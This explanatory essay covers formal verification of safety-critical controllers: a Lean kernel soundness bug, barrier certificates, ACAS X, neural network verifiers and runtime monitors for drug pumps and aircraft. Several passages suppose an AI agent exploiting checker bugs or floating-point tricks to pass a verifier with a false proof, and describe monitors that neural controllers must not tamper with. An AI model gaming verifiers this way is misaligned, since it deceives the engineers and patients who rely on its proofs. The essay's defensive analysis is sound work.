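In July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel led the checker to accept an invalid proof. According to extracts from Lean's postmortem, which skybrian posted as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it because it exploited the bug.

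Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that should never have a proof. Because anything follows from a false statement, an agent could have used the bug to "prove" that a pump giving the maximum dose every five minutes respects its hourly limit. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Lean's release notes (2026) trace the bug to how the kernel handled certain data types that contain other types. If a definition never used one of its arguments, the kernel could fail to check what someone put there. Comparator relied on the same kernel, so it did not stop the trick. A separately written checker called nanoda had a different bug instead, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

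A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so comparator was safe. The developers fixed several more bugs in August. For one of these, according to the notes, nanoda had accepted the same false proof as Lean.

Lean's developers recommend using outside checkers as well as comparator. This is sensible, but it doesn't justify multiplying the checkers' failure rates as if they were independent. Separately written checkers can fail together, as they did on the August bug and as the program versions did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An agent that keeps trying until every checker accepts its proof is also searching for inputs on which they all fail.

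The seL4 project advised worrying about the code and hardware rather than the proof checker, assuming that proof writers would not try to fool the checker. The advice still holds for honest proofs, because the Lean bugs needed strange constructions that a proof about insulin doses would have no reason to contain. Proofs from AI agents need more suspicion. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracted attention because its claim was astonishing, but a false proof that a pump stays within its dose limit would look like a routine success. Once a checker has been repaired, though, a computer can recheck every old proof without anyone rereading them.

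### What carries over to pumps and grids

The 2026 results are most useful for the parts of a controller that don't involve medicine or electricity. An insulin pump has to read radio messages from a sensor and a phone, and no message, however garbled, should crash it. It should also obey only the phone its owner has paired with it. A grid control room needs the same two guarantees for the instructions it sends to power stations. Software engineers can state these guarantees precisely without help from a doctor or a power engineer, and AI agents have now proved similar statements about real code.

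Some adaptation is necessary even here. The programs in Anthropic's theorems read one input and exit, but pump software should never exit. A theorem about it would have to establish that each five-minute cycle finishes on time and leaves the software ready for the next one. This requires invariants again and adds deadlines. Controllers also handle several things at once, and a single-threaded model cannot represent race conditions like the one in Ohio.

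A controller can also do great harm without crashing. The Therac-25 kept running while it delivered overdoses, and MCAS met its requirements. To prevent such accidents, engineers need properties specific to the application, which are hard to generate automatically. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined an earlier Claude model with a verifier and tested the combination on nine control systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. They identify translating written requirements into formal properties as the difficult step.

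Pump makers already have thousands of tests, and Anthropic's method of turning tests into theorems could let them avoid that step for some of these. For example, a test that the pump stops when the sensor reads 3.5 could become a theorem about every reading below 3.9. But the most important tests run on simulated patients. One might check that glucose stays above 3.0 after a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate. The corresponding theorem would cover every meal, but only for the equations in the simulator.

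The underwater vehicle in Forge has the same problem. Suppose its requirements set the distance at which the controller starts avoiding an obstacle at 10 metres, but the vehicle needs 15 metres to turn at full speed. The code can pass all three verifiers and the vehicle will still hit the obstacle at that speed. To prove that the vehicle turns in time, engineers need equations for how it moves through water, just as they need equations for how a body absorbs insulin to prove that a dose is safe.

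## Proving a controller together with the physical process

Software acts at separate moments, but a patient's body keeps changing between them. A drug pump's software might read the concentration in the blood every half hour. It must stop the infusion if the reading is 10 mg per litre or more, and the code does that. At one check the reading is 9.9, so the pump continues, adding 4 mg per litre an hour while the body clears the drug at 10% an hour. By the next check the concentration is 11.4, although the code has met its requirement at every check.

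The danger arose between two checks, when no code was running. To prove that this can't happen, engineers need a model called a hybrid system, which combines the software's discrete steps with differential equations that give the rate at which each physical quantity changes. In this model, the software can change the pump's rate at each check, and the equations determine how the concentration changes until the next check.

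### A barrier for the drug pump

Dividing the earlier equation for the infusion pump by the patient's volume gives:

dx/dt = −kx + u

Here x is the concentration, k is the fraction of the drug cleared per hour, and u is the infusion rate per litre of volume. The earlier patient with failing kidneys, who cleared 2 of 20 litres an hour, has k = 0.1. Let the ceiling X be 10 mg per litre this time, and let U be the highest rate the pump will deliver. The problem is to find the largest safe U.

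A barrier certificate can prove safety without solving the equation. It is a function B that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state. If B is falling wherever it equals zero, the system can never become unsafe. For the pump, B = x − X works, and its rate of change at the ceiling is u − kX, which is at most U − kX. The concentration therefore can't rise at the ceiling if U is at most kX, which is 0.1 × 10, or 1 mg per litre per hour. For a patient with a volume of 20 litres, that is 20 mg an hour.

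At exactly this cap, B can stand still at the ceiling instead of falling. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state the theorem with a strict inequality, which rules this case out. The strictness matters in general. The function (x − X)³ has the same sign as x − X, but its rate of change at the ceiling is zero however fast the pump runs, so a theorem that accepted zero would approve any cap. For the pump, the exact solution settles the matter. If the concentration starts at x₀ and the pump runs at its cap, then after t hours:

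x(t) = x₀e^(−kt) + (U/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

This is a weighted average of x₀ and U/k. Neither is above 10, so the average isn't either, and a lower infusion rate can only reduce it.

The proof assumes that the patient starts at or below 10 mg per litre and gets the drug from no other source. It treats the body as the same well-mixed tank and assumes that k is never below 0.1, although k differs between patients. It also assumes that the motor never exceeds the cap, but it doesn't depend on the dosing algorithm.

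The cap must hold at every instant, not only on average. A pump that delivered each hour's allowance in a single stroke would instantly raise the concentration by 1 mg per litre. Starting from zero, the concentration would pass the ceiling on the 31st stroke. A barrier for a hybrid system must therefore also guarantee that no sudden jump can make B positive.

### Finding the function by optimisation

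For a system with many variables, engineers usually use a tool to find a barrier rather than guess one. They give it the equations, the starting states, the unsafe states and a template, usually a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The tool then searches for coefficients that meet the barrier conditions. Testing whether a polynomial ever goes negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares is never negative. Many tools therefore look for coefficients that let them write each condition as a sum of squares, and standard optimisation programs can do this search.

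The same search can find a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles to a target state. The function is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path towards it. With a constant infusion rate u, the pump's target is u/k, and (x − u/k)² is a Lyapunov function because its rate of change is −2k(x − u/k)². A grid needs both kinds of proof. A barrier could show that frequency stays above 48.8 Hz after a generator fails, and a Lyapunov function could show that the swings that follow die out.

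If the search finds nothing, the system may be unsafe or the template may be too simple, and the failed search doesn't show which. If it finds a formula, the formula may be slightly wrong because of rounding errors, so Kranzlmüller and colleagues insist on a separate formal check. The templates also grow quickly with the number of variables. A degree-four polynomial has 15 coefficients in two variables, 1,001 in ten and about 4.6 million in a hundred. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests, a sum-of-squares tool took 0.8 seconds on a linear system with four variables and 68 seconds on one with eight.

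### Computing the reachable set

A tool can also calculate the reachable set, which is every state the system can get into. For the pump with half-hourly checks, a reading just under 10 can lead to a concentration of almost 11.5 by the next check, which exposes the bad requirement. If the software stops the infusion at 8.4 instead, a reading below 8.4 can lead to a concentration of at most 9.94 by the next check. After a reading of 8.4 or more, the pump is off and the concentration falls. Every half hour that begins with the concentration at or below 10 therefore also ends at or below 10, so this one calculation covers unlimited time.

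Usually the tool has to work forward step by step to a time limit. It takes the system's equations, a range of starting states and a range for each disturbance, and computes a series of shapes that together contain every state the system can reach in that time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with boxes even when part of the system is a neural network. If no box touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the time limit.

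If a box does touch it, that may be a false alarm like those of abstract interpretation, because the boxes overestimate the reachable set. The overestimate can grow at every step. Suppose the true set of states is a square that rotates by an eighth of a turn at each step, as the state of an oscillating system might. An upright box around the tilted square has to be 1.41 times as wide. If the tool then rotates that box and encloses it in a new upright one at each step, the box after one full turn is 16 times as wide as the true set, which hasn't grown. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes that can rotate without this loss, but curved motion still forces some overestimate. Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces helps, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten pieces per variable means a hundred boxes for two variables and ten billion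 for ten.

In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that no algorithm, however fast the computer, can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given unsafe state. A hybrid system can imitate a computer program by storing a whole number n as a physical quantity of size 1/2ⁿ and halving or doubling it to count up or down. An algorithm that worked for every hybrid system could therefore also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Every tool must therefore fail to answer for some systems or restrict the systems it accepts. Proofs about particular systems are still possible, and the one for the pump took a few lines.

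### Proof in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check them. The proof assistant KeYmaera X implements it. In this logic, the pump's safety property is:

(x ≤ X ∧ k > 0 ∧ U ≤ kX) → [(u := ∗; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ U); {x′ = −kx + u})*] x ≤ X

The assumptions are on the left of the arrow. The square brackets contain a program that chooses any rate u, continues only if u is within the cap, and then lets the concentration follow its equation for any length of time. The final star repeats the program any number of times. The formula means that if the assumptions hold, x is at most X after every possible run. Since a run can end at any moment, x is at most X at every moment.

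The proof holds for any length of time and for all values of k, U and X that satisfy the assumptions, whereas a reachable-set calculation usually covers only the ranges someone entered. But people or AI systems have to supply the key ideas, especially the invariants. The remaining arithmetic can also be too hard for the computer, as researchers found when they used this logic on a real aircraft system.

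### The aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes mostly from a large table of scores. An optimisation program filled in the table by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, so, as with many AI-designed controllers, no engineer wrote down a reason for each entry. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked the system while it was still in development. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

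The table was too large to put into a proof, so Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region for each piece of advice: the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice can't collide. For "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", they took the least energetic response the rules allow. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it reaches the required speed, which takes about three seconds from level flight, and then climbs steadily. A pilot who follows the advice will be on or above that path, so the aircraft can't collide with an intruder that stays far enough below the path or to the side of it. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that there will be no collision if each piece of advice is given only when the aircraft are in its safe region.

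*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) describes each region in two ways. One version says that the aircraft are far enough apart at every future moment, which suits a proof. The other is a list of inequalities about the present moment, which a computer can test quickly. An algorithm could in principle derive the second version from the first, but the paper reports that this would have taken unreasonably long with 18 variables. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead constructed the inequalities by hand and proved the two versions equivalent. An earlier attempt to prove safety directly from the inequalities had been much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this case to show how a proof about one version of a model can carry over to another.

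The 2015 comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table's grid. If pilots took three seconds to react, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the safety test and some other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice would have passed, so it doesn't measure how often ACAS X is safe. The 2016 paper limited this test to about 196 billion points at which no earlier advice was in force. It again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those points.

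In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. If both continue, the aircraft will pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder in 22 seconds. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft gains another 155 feet while levelling off, the intruder descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass 66 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began improving. The developers also independently found a similar case in their own simulations.

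Many counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X often waits before giving disruptive advice and corrects itself later. So the 2016 paper also tested whether a second piece of advice could still prevent a collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to respond. In one, both aircraft are descending and the table's advice is to keep descending. An immediate instruction to climb would have prevented a collision, but by the time the pilot could follow different advice, neither the steepest climb nor the steepest descent would be enough. The test took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each.

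These results assume that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and that the system knows every position exactly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, call such limits on the intruder severe and treat the encounter as a game instead. The comparison also covered only the grid points. Between them, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, which can favour advice that is best at none of them. The safe regions apply everywhere and don't depend on the table, so they remain valid when the developers change it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reuses this work to check neural networks that give similar advice.

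### Certificates that neural networks learn

A team of specialists worked out the safe regions for ACAS X, a process that would be too slow for a controller that changes every month. Ammann expects that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests training a second network to act as the barrier or Lyapunov function. A small trusted program can then check the result, as with AI-written proofs, and checking it takes much less work than finding it.

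Training usually penalises the network wherever it breaks one of the conditions at a sample of states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) warns that this alone doesn't produce a certificate, and notes several published barriers that nobody verified. A network can meet the conditions at every sampled state and still break them between samples. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe calculates a guaranteed bound for each condition over a whole box of states. If the bound isn't good enough, it splits the box and tries again, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an exact test for one common type of network, so a tool can prove whether or not a barrier is valid.

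Kranzlmüller and colleagues built the checking into the training. Their program calculates the penalty over whole sets of states, so a penalty of zero proves that the network is a barrier. It succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with two to nine variables. On the system with eight variables, it took one second on average. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 48 seconds and failed in two of ten runs.

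With harder conditions, the checking time still rises steeply as variables are added. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained Lyapunov functions for systems subject to disturbances. Checking that the function always falls took under a second for a pendulum with two variables, more than eight minutes for a small drone with six, and nine and a half hours for a robot arm with eight. If two more variables multiplied the time by the same factor again, the check would take almost four weeks. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also describes systems with many variables as a significant remaining challenge.

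In the largest result, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of 13,659 oscillators, connected like a test model of a power grid, in about 13 minutes, and a road network with 1,000 variables in nine minutes. Their method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any variable or input now never lowers any variable later. It also requires that any state higher than an unsafe state be unsafe too. The program can then check a whole box of states by looking only at its corners, without having to divide it into billions of pieces.

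The drug pump has both properties, since more drug now never means less drug later, and only high concentrations are dangerous. Automatic insulin delivery and grid frequency control do not, because glucose and frequency can be too low as well as too high. The oscillator network was also much easier to control than a real grid because every oscillator had its own control input. The method models time in steps, so it would not by itself detect a concentration that rose above the ceiling and fell back between two checks. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system generally allows behaviour that the original doesn't, which brings back the problem of over-approximation.

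The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to which systems the tools can handle. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests, FOSSIL found a barrier for a nine-variable system in under two seconds, but in Alavi and colleagues' tests it failed to finish within 12 hours on a three-variable system. An AI system that designs a controller could choose, among designs that perform about equally well, one whose behaviour is monotone or otherwise easy to certify.

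## Neural networks in the loop, and monitors that can overrule them

Some AI-designed controllers are themselves neural networks, which calculate a dose or a dispatch instruction directly from sensor readings. Engineers can try to prove that such a network never gives a dangerous command. Or they can verify only a much smaller program that checks each of the network's commands and overrules the dangerous ones.

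### Bounding a network's output

To verify a network directly, engineers specify a region of inputs and a limit on the output. A tool then tries to prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the region. For an insulin pump, the region might be all readings in which glucose is below 3.9 mmol/L and falling, and the limit might be a requested dose of zero. A network could meet that requirement and still request far too much insulin at 8 mmol/L, so engineers need many such requirements. Even a long list won't fully describe good dosing.

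The networks in this research mostly consist of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and calculates:

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The simplest way to bound the output is to track ranges, as in abstract interpretation. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. So does ReLU(b − a), which makes the sum at most 2. This bound is too high, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact maximum. If a is at least b, the output is a − b, and otherwise it is b − a. Neither can exceed 1, so the maximum is 1. If the safe limit were 1.5, tracking ranges alone couldn't prove the output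 safe, but splitting into cases would.

Researchers call this layer-by-layer calculation "bound propagation". Better tools replace the ranges with straight-line bounds written in terms of the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The tiny network's output is therefore at most (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2, which equals 1 without any split because a and b cancel.

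In larger networks the lines are rarely this exact, and the errors build up from layer to layer. If the bound for the whole region is too loose, tools use branch and bound. They split the region, either by the sign of one unit or by cutting an input's range in half, and bound each part separately. They discard the parts they have proved safe and keep splitting the rest. They also test individual inputs to look for one that breaks the limit.

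Every split can double the number of cases, and 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of signs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case because many units keep the same sign throughout the region and need no split.

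### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype of ACAS Xu used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and output one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs and split them into cases only when necessary. It proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that it is never "clear of conflict" when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools had handled only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

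Those original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition, and the same checks have become routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit for each. The overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

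Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries in the main track, including 68 of 69 about networks that approximate power flow. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard a query is. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 queries about image classifiers trained to resist small changes, though 36 of the 60 were chosen because they had taken it more than 100 seconds.

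The verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, made no such errors. Two researchers produced it in two months by having Claude Code write it.

But the organisers usually discover that a "proved" answer is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 queries about image networks, one tool reported 200 proofs and the overall winner reported 123. The set's designers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers.

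A small separate checker, like the one in a proof assistant, would avoid this problem. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that such a checker could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on a verified network has to trust the whole verifier.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, but the networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. A standard 64-bit format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can give slightly different answers to the same input.

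In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on a computer with a particular precision or order of addition. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour.

Ordinary networks seem to be at much less risk. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a program used to guarantee that an image classifier's answer will not change if the image changes slightly. The program has a formal proof, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. On three normally trained classifiers, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. A search over changes of the usual sizes found no false guarantees.

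Murray then altered a classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The classifier still classified 98.33% of its test images correctly, and the program still issued guarantees for 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of the images with guarantees, Murray found a similar image, within the guaranteed distance, that the classifier labelled differently.

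An AI system rewarded for passing a verifier could find a trick like this, just as it could exploit a bug in Lean. Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and require that much extra margin. The theory has been checked in Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit. That would suit a pump, which has five minutes to calculate each dose.

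### Correct advice at every step, and still a collision

The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) tries to prove that following the advice over a whole encounter prevents collisions. It rounds each position and speed to a grid, so that a network of any size behaves like a large table, and then works backwards from collisions. The attempt failed because the search found many near-collisions, even with perfect sensors and ideal manoeuvres.

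Other tools calculate the reachable set of the network and the plant together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them on 12 small control problems. One tool, CORA, took about three seconds to prove that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. For a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system, it proved three scenarios safe and found violations in five. It could not decide whether a spacecraft would keep within its speed limit for 40 seconds while docking, because its overestimate of the reachable set grew too large.

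Verification time depended heavily on how the network was trained. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation network after ordinary training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained for the same task on whole sets of states instead of single ones. Developers who intend to verify a network should therefore plan for it before training. Even then, these proofs cover seconds of operation, while people wear insulin pumps for years, and developers must repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

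### Letting a simpler controller take over

The Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method) does not require proving anything about the network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an unverified advanced controller that can lose control to a backup. The network is the advanced controller. A runtime monitor checks its commands, and the backup takes over when a command fails the check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup can be much less capable than the network, since it only has to keep the system safe.

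The monitor must act while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor accepts a command only if, under every disturbance the model allows, the system will stay safe until the next check and will then be in a recoverable state.

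If the system starts in a recoverable state, it is in one at every check, because an accepted command leads to another recoverable state and the fallback keeps the system in one after a rejected command. This is the same kind of invariant as the one for the dose cap. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so engineers can retrain the network every month without redoing the proof. They still have to verify the fallback, the recoverable states, the monitor's code and the switch, and make sure the network cannot tamper with any of them.

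The drug pump shows how the monitor works. The ceiling is again 10 mg per litre, the patient clears 10% of the drug an hour, and the software checks every half hour. The fallback switches the pump off. If the concentration is x and the pump runs at a rate u, the concentration at the next check will be:

0.951x + 0.488u

Suppose the concentration is 9.0 and the network requests a rate of 4 mg per litre an hour. That would raise the concentration to 10.5, so the monitor rejects the request and the pump stops. A request of 1 would raise it to only 9.05, so the monitor accepts it.

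A safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of handing over control. At 9.0, it would reduce the request from 4 to 2.95, the highest rate that keeps the concentration at or below 10. Many filters use a barrier function, which extends the barrier certificate from a test of a finished controller to a rule for choosing commands. The rule limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. For the pump, it could be:

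u ≤ 0.1x + α(10 − x)

The designers choose the positive number α. At the ceiling, the rule allows a rate of 1, which only replaces what the body clears. If α is 1, the rule allows a rate of 1.9 at a concentration of 9 and 5.5 at a concentration of 5. With a larger α, the rule interferes less but lets the concentration rise towards the ceiling faster. The rule assumes continuous enforcement, so a pump that checks every half hour also needs a proof that covers the time between checks.

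Reinforcement learning researchers often call such a mechanism a shield if it also operates during training, when the program is still trying out commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions chattering, or rapid switching between commands, as a drawback of filters and recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power.

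The fallback can also be too complicated to prove safe in advance. Mehmood and colleagues show that checks during operation can replace that proof. The fallback supplies a planned sequence of commands, and the monitor checks whether the plan is safe. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. In a case study with groups of F-16s, this method prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands.

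### A monitor that has saved pilots

The US Air Force has used a monitor and fallback, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on the F-16 since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

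In Auto GCAS, the unverified controller is the human pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground, and takes over at the last moment. It has also flown on the F-35 since 2019.

Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of these crashes. The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but it is strong evidence that the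 system works when a pilot regains consciousness and the aircraft is already climbing.

Auto GCAS also shows that a fallback can be an active manoeuvre, since an aircraft can't stop safely in the air. But engineers understand aircraft motion very well, the terrain is fixed, and the manoeuvre lasts only seconds, after which the pilot can usually take over again. By contrast, if an insulin pump's neural network fails at midnight, the fallback may have to treat the patient until morning.

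### When stopping does harm

Stopping an insulin pump protects against low glucose for a while. But pumps use fast-acting insulin, which wears off within hours, and a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. On a grid, disconnecting a generator may protect it, but the other generators have to make up the lost supply. Suppose 1,000 batteries each deliver 2 megawatts under the same software, and each monitor disconnects its battery when the frequency looks abnormal. One disturbance could then remove 2,000 megawatts at once, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, and that loss could cause a blackout even though every monitor worked as designed.

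The drug pump has the same problem if the drug stops working below 4 mg per litre. With the pump off, the concentration never rises above the ceiling, but it falls from 10 to 4 mg per litre in about nine hours, and from 5 to 4 in just over two. So switching the pump off only gives someone time to respond.

A constant infusion is a better fallback. At a rate u, the concentration moves steadily towards u/k, where k is the fraction of the drug that the patient clears each hour. If u/k lies between 4 and 10, a concentration that starts in that range stays there indefinitely. A rate of 0.9 leads to a concentration of 9 in the patient who clears 10% an hour and 4.5 in the one who clears 20%, so it is safe for both.

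This works only if the fastest clearance is no more than 2.5 times the slowest, because the rate must be at most 10 times the slowest clearance and at least 4 times the fastest. If the ceiling were 6, the ratio could be no more than 1.5, and no constant rate would be safe for both patients. A proof can't fix this, so doctors would have to measure each patient's clearance, or engineers would have to add a fallback that adjusts to the patient.

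Insulin is harder still, because no constant rate keeps glucose in range after a large meal. Insulin already delivered also keeps working after the pump stops. Suppose glucose is 6 mmol/L, each unit of insulin lowers it by 2, and two units have yet to act. If the patient eats nothing, glucose will fall to about 2 even if the pump stops immediately. The monitor should have refused the earlier dose, when glucose was still normal, so it has to track active insulin as well as the current reading.

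### False alarms

Auto GCAS has to prevent collisions, but Air Combat Command also requires it to activate only when necessary. A sudden pull-up during low-level flight can be dangerous, and pilots would not trust a system that often took control for no reason. The system must therefore act late enough to avoid false alarms and early enough for the recovery to work.

Uncertainty about the plant narrows that interval. Suppose the drug concentration is 9.0 and the network requests a rate of 3.5. The patient who clears 10% an hour would reach 10.27 by the next check, but the one who clears 20% would reach only 9.81. A monitor that can't distinguish the two patients must reject the request for both, which is a false alarm for the one who clears the drug faster. A better model of the individual patient would prevent the false alarm without weakening the guarantee.

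Even a low error rate produces regular false alarms when checks are frequent. A pump that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so if one in a thousand gives a false alarm, the patient gets about two false alarms a week. If the network makes a dangerous request once a month, about nine alarms in ten are false. People who get alarms like that often learn to ignore them or switch the device off.

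A good fallback makes false alarms less harmful, since an unnecessary hour at a steady infusion rate does much less damage than an hour without treatment. But if false alarms are frequent, the patient will often get the fallback's treatment instead of the network's. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Verifying the network directly could help, for instance by proving that its commands pass the monitor's check throughout the normal range of readings.

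### When both programs trust the same sensor

A monitor can allow for a sensor error of known size. If a drug reading of 9.0 could be wrong by 0.5, the monitor has to use 9.5, and the highest rate it can accept drops from 2.95 to 1.98. The proof still holds, though the patient may get less of the drug.

A stuck sensor is more dangerous. Suppose the reading stays at 5 while the network requests a rate of 4. At every check, the monitor predicts a concentration of 6.7 and accepts the request, but the true concentration passes the ceiling after about an hour and a half. This can happen even if the network and the monitor are both free of errors, just as the MCAS software met its requirements while it acted on a false angle. If the network and the monitor share a sensor, proofs about the software can't make the system safer than that sensor.

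A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons. Two identical glucose sensors on the same patch of skin might both read too low when the wearer lies on them. The pump's record of what it has delivered is a more independent check. In the example, the model predicts 6.7 after half an hour, so a reading still at 5 shows that something is wrong. The monitor can then switch to the constant infusion, which needs no sensor. This check is less reliable for glucose, because an unannounced snack can also make the reading differ from the prediction.

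The hourly dose cap from the first section does not use glucose readings, so a false reading cannot affect it. The cap is too crude to keep glucose in range, but it limits the overdose even if the sensor, the network and the more sophisticated monitor all fail together.

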